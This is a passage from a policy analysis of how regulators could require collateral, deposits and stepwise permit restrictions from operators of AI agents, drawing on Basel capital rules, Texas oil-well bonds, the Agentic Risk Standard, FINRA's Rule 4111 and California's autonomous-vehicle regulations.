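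The formula may already cover losses caused by some agents. The listed causes of loss include "model errors" and system misoperation, and a bank must count losses from outsourced work if it bears them. So where regulators use the multiplier, a large bank could have to hold more capital if its rented agent sends money to the wrong account and the bank doesn't recover it.

National supervisors can set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which removes the effect of past losses. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association that collects banks' loss data, lists Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom among those that chose this. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses. India has issued rules that count them but has not set a start date.

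The British regulator gave three reasons. Capital rises too slowly as losses mount. Rare, very large losses differ too much from one another to predict the next one well. And a bank's business changes over ten years, but the formula weights a loss from nine years ago the same as one from last year. The regulator prefers to assess such banks individually and raise their capital requirements where necessary.

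The United States has changed its plans more than once. Its 2023 proposal would have let a bad loss record raise a bank's requirement without letting a good one lower it. In September 2024, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision that would drop loss history. The banking agencies issued new proposals in March 2026 (Debevoise, 2026), which include a requirement for operational risk (Federal Reserve, 2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Fed was preparing to finalise the rules.

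The British reasons rest on argument rather than data, but the Federal Reserve economists Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis tested the question in 2016 using data from large American banks. They found that past losses helped predict a bank's exposure to very large ones, and that the number of past losses was especially informative. American workers' compensation insurers rely on the same pattern when they give small claims more weight than large ones. The Basel formula does not account for the number of losses, so one loss of €100 million counts as much as a thousand losses of €100,000. Regulators could have fixed this by capping the amount that counts from any one loss. A formula for operators of agents would also need such a cap.

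### What happened when Texas required bonds

Oil and gas production in Texas provides some of the best evidence on how collateral affects an industry. A producer that abandons a well without plugging it can contaminate groundwater. Small producers could avoid paying for the damage by going bankrupt, which left the state with the unplugged wells, known as orphan wells.

Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, and a law passed in 2001 extended the requirement to all of them. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, often years earlier. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't yet need one.

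The requirement pushed about 6% of producers out of the market, an increase of almost 70% on the normal rate of exit. Those that left were mostly small and were more likely to have poor environmental records. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the annual rates of exit for firms that were already producing before 1997, with years running from March to February:

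| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Among firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut production by about 5% on average, while the largest did not change theirs. The good wells mostly kept producing under new operators. In the year the rule took effect, 12.8% of the high-quality leases held by the smallest 60% of firms changed hands, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years.

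Environmental damage fell sharply. After the rule, firms leaving the industry orphaned about three wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% per lease. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs in use.

The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exit. It comes from comparing Texas before and after June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any producer had to comply. Other changes in the industry could account for part of the fall. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, which is still large. Boomhower also checked Texas's other new rules from those years and found they were mainly procedural.

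The size of a Texas bond depended on the number or depth of a firm's wells, not on the firm's conduct, which affected the price instead. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's ability to pay for damage and its history of safe operation. A producer with a bad record therefore paid more for the same bond, or couldn't get one. The study is good evidence that compulsory collateral can drive out careless firms when private underwriters look at their records. It doesn't show what happens when a regulator demands more collateral after an incident. On public land, federal officials can do this by raising the bond of a producer with a history of violations, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025).

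Bonds have to be large enough to matter. Taxpayers for Common Sense cites a 2019 Government Accountability Office finding that federal bonds averaged $2,122 per well, about 3% of the average cleanup cost. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Texas regulators still estimated that the state had about 8,300 orphan wells, according to the Texas Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025).

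Large companies can also pass the risk on. Boomhower and two other economists found that large oil and gas companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable firms, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026). A bank could similarly hire a thinly financed contractor to run its riskiest agents. Basing collateral on what an agent could damage, regardless of who runs it, would make this less attractive.

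### When the firm has no cash to deposit

A regulator is most likely to demand more collateral after an incident, when the operator may already be paying compensation, losing customers and repairing its systems. The demand can cause the failure that the collateral is supposed to insure against. In September 2008 credit-rating agencies downgraded the insurer AIG, and its contracts required it to post billions of dollars in extra collateral. AIG didn't have the cash, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

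Suppose an operator has a 5% chance of failing this year and would leave $300,000 of unpaid claims if it did, so the expected shortfall is $15,000. An extra deposit of $150,000 would halve the unpaid claims. But if finding that money raised the operator's chance of failure above 10%, the expected shortfall would be larger than before. This calculation leaves out the losses to the operator's staff and customers if it closed. The deposit might still be justified if it made the operator more careful.

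A cash deposit can also tie up money needed for the repairs it is meant to encourage. McLeland of M&K, a small oil producer in Wyoming, said that higher federal bonds would leave the company with less money both to run its wells and to plug them (Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule* (2025)). Producers have an interest in saying this, but the problem is real. A producer can't plug a well with money held in a bond account, so it has to find the money elsewhere and then wait for the regulator to return the bond. An operator of agents would face the same problem if it needed the cash to pay staff to review its agents' actions.

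Small firms feel this most, because they have less cash and borrow on worse terms. Some of the small producers that left Texas were probably too risky to keep. Others may have left because underwriting a small bond costs nearly as much as underwriting a large one, and their exit would be a real loss. A regulator that sees only the number of exits can't tell the two groups apart.

A regulator can ask for more protection in several ways without demanding all the cash at once. Suppose an operator runs up to 20 jobs at a time, and each could cost a customer at most $5,000. The operator has deposited $50,000, half of the $100,000 it could owe if every job failed. After an incident, the regulator wants collateral to cover the full $100,000.

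| Remedy | Cash needed at once | Most the operator could owe | Collateral at once | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deposit now | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Deposit over ten months | $5,000 | $100,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| Surety bond at 5% a year | $2,500 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Limit of 10 jobs at a time | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

Phasing in the deposit is easiest for the operator but leaves customers exposed in the first months, when the cause of the incident may not have been fixed. It also gives firms time to lobby. A 2024 federal rule raised the minimum bond for a single oil and gas lease from $10,000 to $150,000 and gave producers until June 2027 to comply. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) reports that by July 2026 there was a proposal to return to the old minimums.

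The surety bond would work less well in practice than the table suggests. A surety asked to bond an operator just after an incident may refuse, or demand cash collateral of its own, which would tie up the operator's cash again. A state can help where sureties won't. Wyoming has started a $45 million pool, funded by existing industry fees, to help oil and gas producers meet bonding rules without tying up their capital (Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026)). In any pool, careful members may end up paying for careless ones. Charging members according to their records would reduce this, but it would again leave the firms with the worst records short of cash.

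Limiting the number of jobs protects customers immediately and requires no cash, though here it would cost the operator up to half of its revenue. Each further $5,000 the operator deposits would raise the limit by one job. This seems the best default after an incident, because the operator can choose how fast to rebuild its collateral and no customer goes uncovered in the meantime.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a system that applies this kind of rule to AI agents. Before an agent acts, the operator or a surety must have posted a bond that covers the most the operator could owe on all open actions plus the new one. If an action goes wrong, the system first tries to undo the damage, for example by restoring a database from a backup, and the bond pays only for what remains.

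In tests on a database, the bonds cut uncompensated harm by about 50% compared with a system that had only permission checks and local recovery. An ordinary escrow account controlled by one company did just as well, so the improvement came from setting the money aside, not from using a blockchain. A blockchain is useful mainly when the operator and customer have no company they both trust to hold the money.

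An exposure limit needs a credible maximum loss for each action. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore exclude stolen data, public leaks, irreversible transfers and physical harm, even if a contract nominally caps their cost. They would require human approval before the agent takes any action that risks these harms.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of these excluded risks, which arises when an agent handles a user's money. Its Agentic Risk Standard is a set of open-source rules for holding and releasing payments. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, two universities and two start-ups that build payment or trading systems for agents published the standard on 8 April.

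For a job such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee. An escrow account holds the fee until an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreed criteria, then pays the provider or refunds the user.

A job such as exchanging currency is riskier, because the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. It works as follows:

1. The user and the provider sign an agreement that defines the task, the fee and what counts as success, and the user puts the fee in escrow.
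2. An underwriter estimates the chance of failure. It quotes a premium for the user and an amount of collateral for the provider. In the paper's example of converting $10 into Canadian dollars, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1.
3. If both accept, the system releases the money to the agent. If either refuses, the user can cancel or go ahead without cover.
4. The agent does the job, and the provider submits evidence such as a bank receipt.
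5. The evaluator decides whether the job succeeded. After a covered failure, the provider forfeits collateral and the underwriter pays the rest of the user's loss, up to the policy limit.

The standard leaves the pricing to underwriters. For a simulation, Hua, Peng and colleagues used a simple model in which p is the estimated chance of failure, M is the money involved and λ is the underwriter's margin:

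$$\text{collateral} = \sigma M, \qquad \text{premium} = p(1-\sigma)M(1+\lambda), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(p-m)}}$$

The fraction σ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the risk increases. It equals one half when p is m, and s sets how steeply it rises. With m at 0.2, s at 10 and no margin, a $10,000 job gives:

| Estimated chance of failure | Provider's collateral | User's premium |
|---|---|---|
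| 5% | $1,824 | $409 |
| 15% | $3,775 | $934 |
| 40% | $8,808 | $477 |

The user pays less to insure the riskiest job than the medium-risk one, because the provider's collateral covers most of the loss. That collateral gives risky providers a strong reason to improve or leave, if the underwriter can recognise them.

The simulation ran 5,000 jobs in which the average chance of losing the money was 15%. Providers agreed to post collateral less often as the amount rose, from 90% of the time when it was negligible to 10% when it equalled the money involved. When a provider refused, half of the users went ahead without cover.

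With perfect estimates of risk and no margin, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61%. When the margin doubled the premium, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. The collateral also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which reduced the number of failures by 12% to 23%.

These figures overstate the benefit to users because they don't count the premiums users paid. The paper also calls the underwriter insolvent when it charges no margin, since it ended $1,412 down. But a premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average, so this loss looks like bad luck in a single simulated run. A real underwriter would still need a margin and some capital to survive such losses.

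Errors in estimating risk had a much larger effect. When the underwriter missed all of the risk, its premiums were so low that users bought cover for 82% of jobs, and it lost $67,483. An underwriter could make this mistake after operators switched to a new model whose failures nobody had yet measured. Hua and colleagues see estimating risk as the main obstacle to the standard. They didn't calibrate the simulation to real agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much the standard would save in practice.

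The standard's collateral depends on the risk of each job, and no rule ties it to the provider's past conduct. The simulated users look at 100 earlier jobs when deciding whether to buy cover, but the underwriter works from the true chance of failure, with errors added. A real underwriter would have to estimate that chance and could use the provider's record. Suppose an incident raised its estimate from 3.6% to 6.4%, the same change as in the earlier example of careful and careless operators. With the settings in the table, collateral on a $10,000 job would rise from about $1,620 to $2,040, and the premium from about $300 to $510. The provider would need only about $420 more collateral for each job, which is much easier to find than a large deposit covering its whole business.

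Many harms fall outside the standard because there is no agreed way to price them. Hua and colleagues list false information, biased output, defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm. The standard also protects only users who commission a job, as does the verifiable agent insurance described earlier. If a trading agent breaks into another company's systems to get better prices, the user may count the job as a success, and that company has no claim on the collateral.

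## A deposit triggered by misconduct: the US rule for brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since January 2022, its Rule 4111 has let it order a firm to put cash or securities as collateral into a restricted deposit, an account the firm can't withdraw from without FINRA's consent. Unlike the Texas bonds, the deposit applies only to firms with records of misconduct.

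### Evidence that misconduct repeats

FINRA wanted the rule because its disciplinary cases often ended too late to help customers. It explained in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) that it can bring a case only after a firm has broken a rule, and that several rounds of appeal can then delay the sanction. By the time the appeals end, the firm may have left the industry without paying the customers it owes.

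A deposit based on past conduct makes sense only if past conduct predicts future conduct. FINRA cited a 2015 study by its own economists, who found that regulatory actions and customer claims against brokers helped predict later harm to investors. It also cited *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), a study by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru of all financial advisers registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. According to the SEC notice, misconduct as much as nine years old was still highly correlated with new misconduct.

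About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have worse misconduct records. This is a reason to judge a firm partly by the people it employs, as Rule 4111 does.

A rule based only on advisers' past records can miss most new misconduct. If 7% of advisers have a record and are five times as likely as average to offend, they account for about 35% of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records account for the other 65%.

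### Six measures of a firm's record

FINRA calculates six measures for each firm every year, as of 1 June. The definitions in FINRA's *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations* are long, but they amount to this:

| Measure | What FINRA counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: resolved cases | Customer awards, settlements of at least $15,000, regulatory sanctions, convictions | Past five years |
| Staff: pending cases | Investigations, regulatory actions, criminal charges | Open on 1 June |
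| Staff: trouble at earlier firms | Departures after allegations, internal reviews | Past five years, or still open |
| Firm: resolved cases | Customer awards, regulatory sanctions, convictions | Past five years |
| Firm: pending cases | Regulatory actions, criminal charges | Open on 1 June |
| Staff from expelled firms | People who spent at least a year at a firm that has been expelled | Left it in the past five years |

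"Staff" here means registered staff, who are mostly brokers and their supervisors. FINRA divides each count by the number of registered staff who worked at the firm at any time in the past year, so headcount is the measure of exposure. It then compares the result with the threshold for the firm's size band. There are seven bands, and the thresholds generally fall as firms get larger.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* gives the example of a firm with four registered staff. The threshold for resolved cases against staff at a firm that small is 0.50 per person, so the firm reaches it with two cases in five years (4 × 0.50). One case would give only 0.25. In another of FINRA's examples, a firm of 100 reaches the 0.03 threshold for staff from expelled firms once it employs three such people.

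The higher thresholds for small firms roughly allow for luck, as credibility does in insurance, but don't eliminate its effect. The threshold for resolved cases against staff is 0.20 per person at a firm of 10 to 19 people and 0.10 at a firm of 500 or more. Suppose the average person has 0.03 such cases in five years. A ten-person firm with average staff would then have about a 4% chance of reaching its threshold of two cases, while a similar firm of 500 would have almost no chance of reaching its threshold of 50.

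A firm therefore meets FINRA's test only if it reaches at least two thresholds and has at least two events. One of the thresholds must be for resolved cases or for staff from expelled firms, so unresolved accusations alone can't trigger the rule. Longo reports in *Finra's Risky Broker-Dealer Rule Has Significant Gaps, PIABA President Says* that only 1.3% of firms would have met the test in 2019. The share was 2.5% among mid-sized firms and zero among large ones.

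### From a bad record to a deposit

Meeting the test only starts the process. A firm then goes through these steps:

1. FINRA's staff review the events. They disregard duplicates and cases that had nothing to do with how the firm sold investments, and they consider whether the firm has already fixed the problem. They can close the case at this point.
2. A firm that has met the test for the first time gets one chance to escape by cutting staff. It has 30 business days to dismiss enough people to fall below the thresholds, and it can't rehire them for a year.
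3. FINRA sets a maximum deposit, based on the firm's finances, its record and the claims against it. FINRA wants this to be large enough to change the firm's behaviour without forcing it out of business.
4. The firm meets FINRA's staff. They presume that it should be a "restricted firm" and that it should pay the maximum, and the firm has to rebut each presumption. It can show that FINRA counted events it should have left out. To reduce the deposit, it can show that the full amount would cause undue hardship and that a smaller one would still protect investors, or that limits on its business would do so instead.
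5. FINRA decides within 30 days. It can also restrict the firm's business, for example by limiting new customer accounts or requiring an outside audit.
6. The firm can ask for a hearing within seven days. While it waits, it has to deposit only 25% of the required amount, or 25% of its average spare capital over the previous year if that is less.

The thresholds work automatically, but the presumptions leave room for judgment while making the firm do most of the work of changing FINRA's mind.

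The firm can't recover its deposit by resigning from FINRA. Even after FINRA lifts the designation, the firm needs FINRA's consent to withdraw the money, and the presumption is that FINRA will refuse if customers still have large claims pending or unpaid awards. A firm that has left the industry can normally use the money to pay those awards. If the firm has made the deposit, this gives departing owners a reason to settle with customers.

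The deposit burdens the firm mainly by tying up money, which also stops counting towards the liquid capital that brokerage firms must hold. FINRA doesn't confiscate the deposit if the firm misbehaves again, so the deposit gives a weaker incentive to behave well than the bond Becker and Stigler proposed for officials. Customers have no direct claim on it either.

### Firms dismissed brokers before FINRA restricted anyone

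The first annual calculation used records as of 1 June 2022. That year, firms began to change whom they hired and to dismiss brokers with marks on their records, according to Rozen (2024) in the trade publication AdvisorHub. Lawyers for the firms said that FINRA had sent letters in late summer and autumn offering the one-time chance to cut staff. One lawyer said most of his clients had done everything they could to stay well below the thresholds.

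In June 2023 FINRA gained the power to label restricted firms on BrokerCheck, its public database of firms and brokers. The label may cost a firm more than the deposit does, because it gives customers a reason to avoid the firm. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2022) acknowledged that the label might put some firms out of business. One critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *Finra can start indicating on BrokerCheck whether firm is 'restricted'* objected that the label shows only a firm's current status, so an investor can't tell a single restriction from a long pattern of them.

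A consulting firm checked the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones for Rozen and found none that had been labeled restricted by March 2024. If 1.3% of the active firms had met the test, as in 2019, about 44 would have entered the process each year. FINRA declined to tell Rozen whether it had restricted any firms.

### Reid & Rudiger

FINRA's case against Reid & Rudiger, a small New York firm, shows how the rule works. The firm had about 300 customers and revenue of $3 million in 2024. On 1 June 2025, FINRA counted ten registered staff over the previous year and seven events on their records.

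Three were resolved cases. One of the firm's founders, Clifford Reid, settled a customer's claim for $21,000 in August 2021. In December 2021, arbitrators awarded $98,666 to a customer of the other founder, chief executive Edward Rudiger Jr. The firm settled another claim over Rudiger's conduct for $15,000 in May 2023. The three cases amounted to 0.30 per person, above the threshold of 0.20.

The other four were pending. In August 2024 FINRA had sent Reid, Rudiger and two supervisors formal letters warning that its staff intended to recommend disciplinary action. These gave a measure of 0.40, against a threshold of 0.10.

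FINRA offered the firm the staff cut in October 2025, and the firm declined. Dismissing Rudiger alone would probably have been enough, because the remaining nine people would have had one resolved case among them, a measure of only 0.11. But Rudiger ran the firm, and without him the firm would still have employed the supervisors FINRA was investigating.

In FINRA's *Expedited Decision* (2026), the hearing officer, Michael Dixon, set out how the staff arrived at a deposit. The rule lists what they must consider but contains no formula, so they devised one to treat firms consistently:

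| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the range: 5% of average quarterly pay | $23,348 |
| Top of the range: 10% of average quarterly revenue | $75,667 |
| Position in the range for a score of 8 out of 9 | $66,947 |
| Doubled because of pending claims | $133,894 |
| Rounded down by a committee | $133,000 |

The score came from three questions, each worth one to three points. The firm got two points because its staff's records were neither better nor worse than a year earlier, three for failing to improve its supervision, and three because an inspection had led to the disciplinary case. FINRA doubled the result because customers' pending claims of $6.07 million exceeded both the firm's spare capital of $333,674 and half of its average quarterly revenue.

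The firm contested both the designation and the amount. It argued that it had settled two of the claims cheaply to avoid legal costs, and that these settlements didn't show it was dangerous. Dixon replied that the rule counts any settlement of at least $15,000, whatever the reason. The rule is harsh on a firm that settles a weak claim, but a regulator that examined the motive for every settlement would have to retry the cases.

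The firm also wanted the four pending cases to count as one, because they came from a single investigation. Dixon found that the rule counts entries on people's records, not investigations. Counting the cases as one would not have changed the result, since one case among ten people would still have reached the threshold of 0.10.

The firm's most interesting objection was that FINRA had a conflict of interest. FINRA decides whom to investigate, and a firm can cross a threshold because of FINRA's own warning letters, before anyone has proved misconduct. Dixon answered that the rule plainly includes pending investigations, which doesn't really address the conflict. The requirement for a second measure offers better protection, because FINRA could not have restricted this firm without the customers' settlements and award. A regulator of AI agents that counted its own open investigations would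 need a similar safeguard.

On hardship, one of the supervisors testified that paying the deposit would leave the firm little money for its other obligations. Dixon noted that the firm had earned $99,237 in the first two months of 2026, a rate of more than $500,000 a year, and concluded that it could afford the deposit. But the firm had lost money in 2025, and it stopped operating three weeks after the hearing in April 2026.

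FINRA had already expelled Reid & Rudiger when Dixon upheld the $133,000 deposit on 29 June 2026. The decision nevertheless describes the firm as still a member, waiting for FINRA to approve its withdrawal. According to FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026), FINRA cancelled the firm's registration on 1 June over unpaid fees and expelled it on 17 June for trading customers' accounts excessively to generate commissions. Kelly (2026), in *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*, reported that the firm had been shutting down for weeks.

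FINRA can suspend or cancel a firm's membership if it doesn't pay its deposit, but that gives a firm it has already expelled no reason to pay. While the hearing was pending, the firm owed only a quarter of the deposit, or $33,250, so FINRA could have counted on having only that much in the account when the firm closed.

### How the deposit compares with the harm

FINRA found that the excessive trading in 20 accounts over nearly six years cost customers about $2.7 million. Even the full deposit would have covered only 5% of that loss and about 2% of the pending claims. In the settlement, FINRA did not order the firm or its founders to repay customers, because it had expelled the firm and barred the founders from the industry. It suspended the two supervisors for three months and fined them $5,000 each, payable only if they return to the industry.

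FINRA's formula always produces small deposits relative to a firm's business. FINRA can normally require at most twice 10% of a quarter's revenue, or 5% of a year's. If the firm's cost of capital is 10% a year, a $133,000 deposit costs it $13,300 annually. The trading in the 20 accounts brought in about $2 million in commissions, or roughly $350,000 a year, so the deposit alone would not have made the trading unprofitable. The public label and limits on new accounts might have had more effect.

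The deposit also came too late. FINRA demanded the money in February 2026, more than two years after the excessive trading ended in October 2023. The two-measure test caused part of the delay. If the firm already had ten registered staff in June 2022, the two cases resolved in 2021 would have brought it exactly to the first threshold then, 17 months before the trading ended. It reached a second threshold only when FINRA sent its warning letters in August 2024, and the next annual calculation was in June 2025. Acting on one measure would have been faster, but it would also have caught more firms that were just unlucky.

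A regulator of AI agents could recalculate after each confirmed incident instead of once a year. It could also collect a basic deposit before an operator starts work, so that some money is already set aside if the operator fails.

### Whether the threat worked

By mid-2026 FINRA had begun to use the rule, though probably not often. FINRA's *Office of Hearing Officers* page lists a decision of 14 July 2026 about Spartan Capital Securities. Its number is in the same series as the Reid & Rudiger decision, which suggests that a second firm had contested its treatment under the rule.

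There may be so few cases because the threat of restriction changed firms' behavior before FINRA had to act. Firms knew the thresholds in advance and could count their own events, and some dismissed brokers to stay below them. A perfectly effective deterrent would produce no cases, so the absence of restricted firms does not by itself show that the rule failed.

The other explanation is that firms can escape the rule too easily. FINRA's staff can close a case after their internal review, and a firm can dismiss a few people without improving how it supervises the rest. A firm can also dilute its record by adding people with clean records, and the rule counts anyone registered with the firm for even one day in the previous year. Reid & Rudiger could have brought its measure of resolved cases below 0.20 by adding six such people. FINRA's staff might notice this in their review, but the formula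 doesn't adjust for it. A firm can also close, and its owners may try to start again under another name.

Lawyers for investors have generally taken the second view. PIABA, an association of these lawyers, objected in its *Comment Letter* that the proposed rule tried to give firms an incentive to comply instead of making them comply. Joe Peiffer, its president in 2024, criticized FINRA for being slow to use the rule. These lawyers earn their living by suing brokerage firms, but they also see many of the customers who lose money.

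The dismissals are the best evidence that the rule changed anything, but they fit both explanations. Suppose firms dismissed 100 brokers who each had a 5% chance of new misconduct every year. If all of them left the industry, there would be five fewer cases a year on average. If 44 found jobs at other brokerage firms and behaved as before, there would be only 2.8 fewer, and the other 2.2 would harm their new firms' customers.

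FINRA could settle much of this by publishing how many firms meet the test each year, and how many of those avoid a deposit through the internal review, by cutting staff, by rebutting the presumptions or by closing. The number of firms that meet the test should fall if the threat of a deposit is working. If deposits are too easy to avoid, many firms should keep meeting the test without having to make one.

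Researchers could also use BrokerCheck to follow the dismissed brokers and see how many found new jobs in the industry and attracted new complaints. At the firms that dismissed them, the important measure is the change in complaints against the staff who stayed, since losing the worst brokers lowers a firm's complaint rate even if nobody else behaves better. The comparison would have to allow for firms whose records improve only because an unlucky period has ended, which researchers could estimate from how much similar firms improved before 2022.

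Settlements should be checked separately, because a cluster just below $15,000 since 2022 would suggest that firms were keeping them small to protect their records. Complaints that customers file themselves are harder for a firm to manipulate, so they would be a better measure of whether investors are safer.

The rule seems to have changed whom firms employ, but nobody has shown that it reduced harm to customers. An operator of AI agents could respond to a similar rule by retiring the agent with the worst record. That would help only if the agent was the problem, so a regulator should also check that the operator has fixed its own settings and supervision before letting it avoid a deposit.

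## Restricting permissions in steps: driverless cars, drivers and doctors

A deposit can help pay for harm, but it doesn't stop a faulty agent from repeating a mistake. A regulator can do that by restricting what the operator may do. How well this works depends largely on whether the regulator can restrict permissions in small steps, because a regulator that can only shut an operator down will usually take no action.

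Suppose an operator's agents are worth $10 million a year to its customers. One feature, which accounts for $1 million of that, causes $3 million of harm a year to other people. Closing the operator would cost customers $10 million to prevent $3 million of harm, so a sensible regulator won't do it. Switching off the feature would cost them only $1 million, which is worthwhile even if the regulator is only 50% sure the feature is at fault, because the expected reduction in harm is still $1.5 million.

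Operators can make the same calculation. If they expect the regulator to act only after a disaster, smaller incidents carry no penalty. Restrictions that tighten in steps make the threat believable, much as escalating fines do for polluters. But a regulator with many small steps available may keep taking them against a firm it ought to close.

### California's first driverless rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a human driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially. Its 2018 rules, the first to allow cars with no driver, let it sanction a company in two ways, by suspending its permit, which the company might later get back, or by revoking it. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing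 for a hearing that June, the DMV had acted against only two companies, although 58 held testing permits at the peak.

One was Pony.ai. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Small rounding errors had triggered a false signal that the software had lost track of the car's position, and the software shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and federal regulators accepted the repair for the three cars affected.

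The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit that November. In May 2022 it revoked the company's permit to test with a safety driver, because Pony.ai had not properly monitored its test drivers' driving records. Pony.ai could test again from late 2022, but only with a safety driver, and it has since moved its operations out of California.

The separate permits gave the DMV a crude middle step, since a company that lost its driverless permit could still test with someone at the wheel. But a company selling driverless rides had to close that service if it lost the permit.

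The DMV had this problem with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 another state regulator allowed Cruise to offer commercial rides around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV considered removing Cruise from the road too drastic, so it got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Cruise presumably agreed because the alternative was a suspension, but the DMV could not have ordered the cut if Cruise had refused. Halving a fleet also halves the number of incidents at best, because each remaining car is as dangerous as before.

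On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash by showing officials a video but pausing it before the dragging began. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. (The Assembly's briefing calls this both a revocation and a suspension.) Cruise never got them back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and now uses the technology in its driver-assistance system.

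Less than three months after getting permission to expand, Cruise had no driverless service. Milder sanctions might have dealt with the blocked junctions earlier, but they probably would not have saved the company after October. A regulator can restrict a company in steps only if it can trust the company's reports of each incident.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it can now restrict a commercial permit in several ways, separately or together:

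- by reducing the number of vehicles in an area
- by narrowing the conditions in which they may drive, such as the places, types of road or weather
- by shortening their hours
- by requiring a test driver or support worker in each vehicle

The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also mentions limits on speed. The rules don't specify which restriction follows which incident, so the DMV decides case by case.

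How quickly a restriction starts depends on the danger:

| | Ordinary restriction | Imminent hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 30 days | None |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days | 5 days |
| When the hearing takes place | Before the restriction starts | Within 21 days of the request |
| If the hearing is still pending | The start date moves back | The restriction stays in force |

The hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of its employees, which gives companies less protection than an independent judge would. But a mistaken restriction does much less damage than a mistaken suspension, so imposing a restriction before a hearing is easier to justify.

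To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has corrected the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no minimum period, so a company that fixes the fault quickly can recover quickly. But they also set no deadline for the DMV's decision, and a company that expects a long wait has less reason to hurry, as in Harrington's model.

Companies now also have to earn their permissions in stages. A company with ordinary-sized vehicles must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer driverless rides. For heavy lorries, which California had banned from driving autonomously, each stage is 500,000 miles. A company that wants to add a new area or type of road to an existing permit, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, must test for another 25,000 miles with ordinary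 vehicles or 250,000 with heavy ones.

These distances are long enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. A fault that appears once in a million miles has about a 2.5% chance of showing up in 25,000 miles, 5% in 50,000 and 39% in 500,000. The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe.

The DMV also changed what companies report. Companies used to count every time someone switched off the autonomous mode during testing, even when a test driver was just being cautious. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explained that these counts gave little useful information about safety. Companies now report system failures, cars stranded in traffic and, during testing, sudden braking. An insurer counting near misses by AI agents would also have difficulty getting useful safety information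 from the counts.

### Traffic tickets for a fleet

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an autonomous car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The company has to forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

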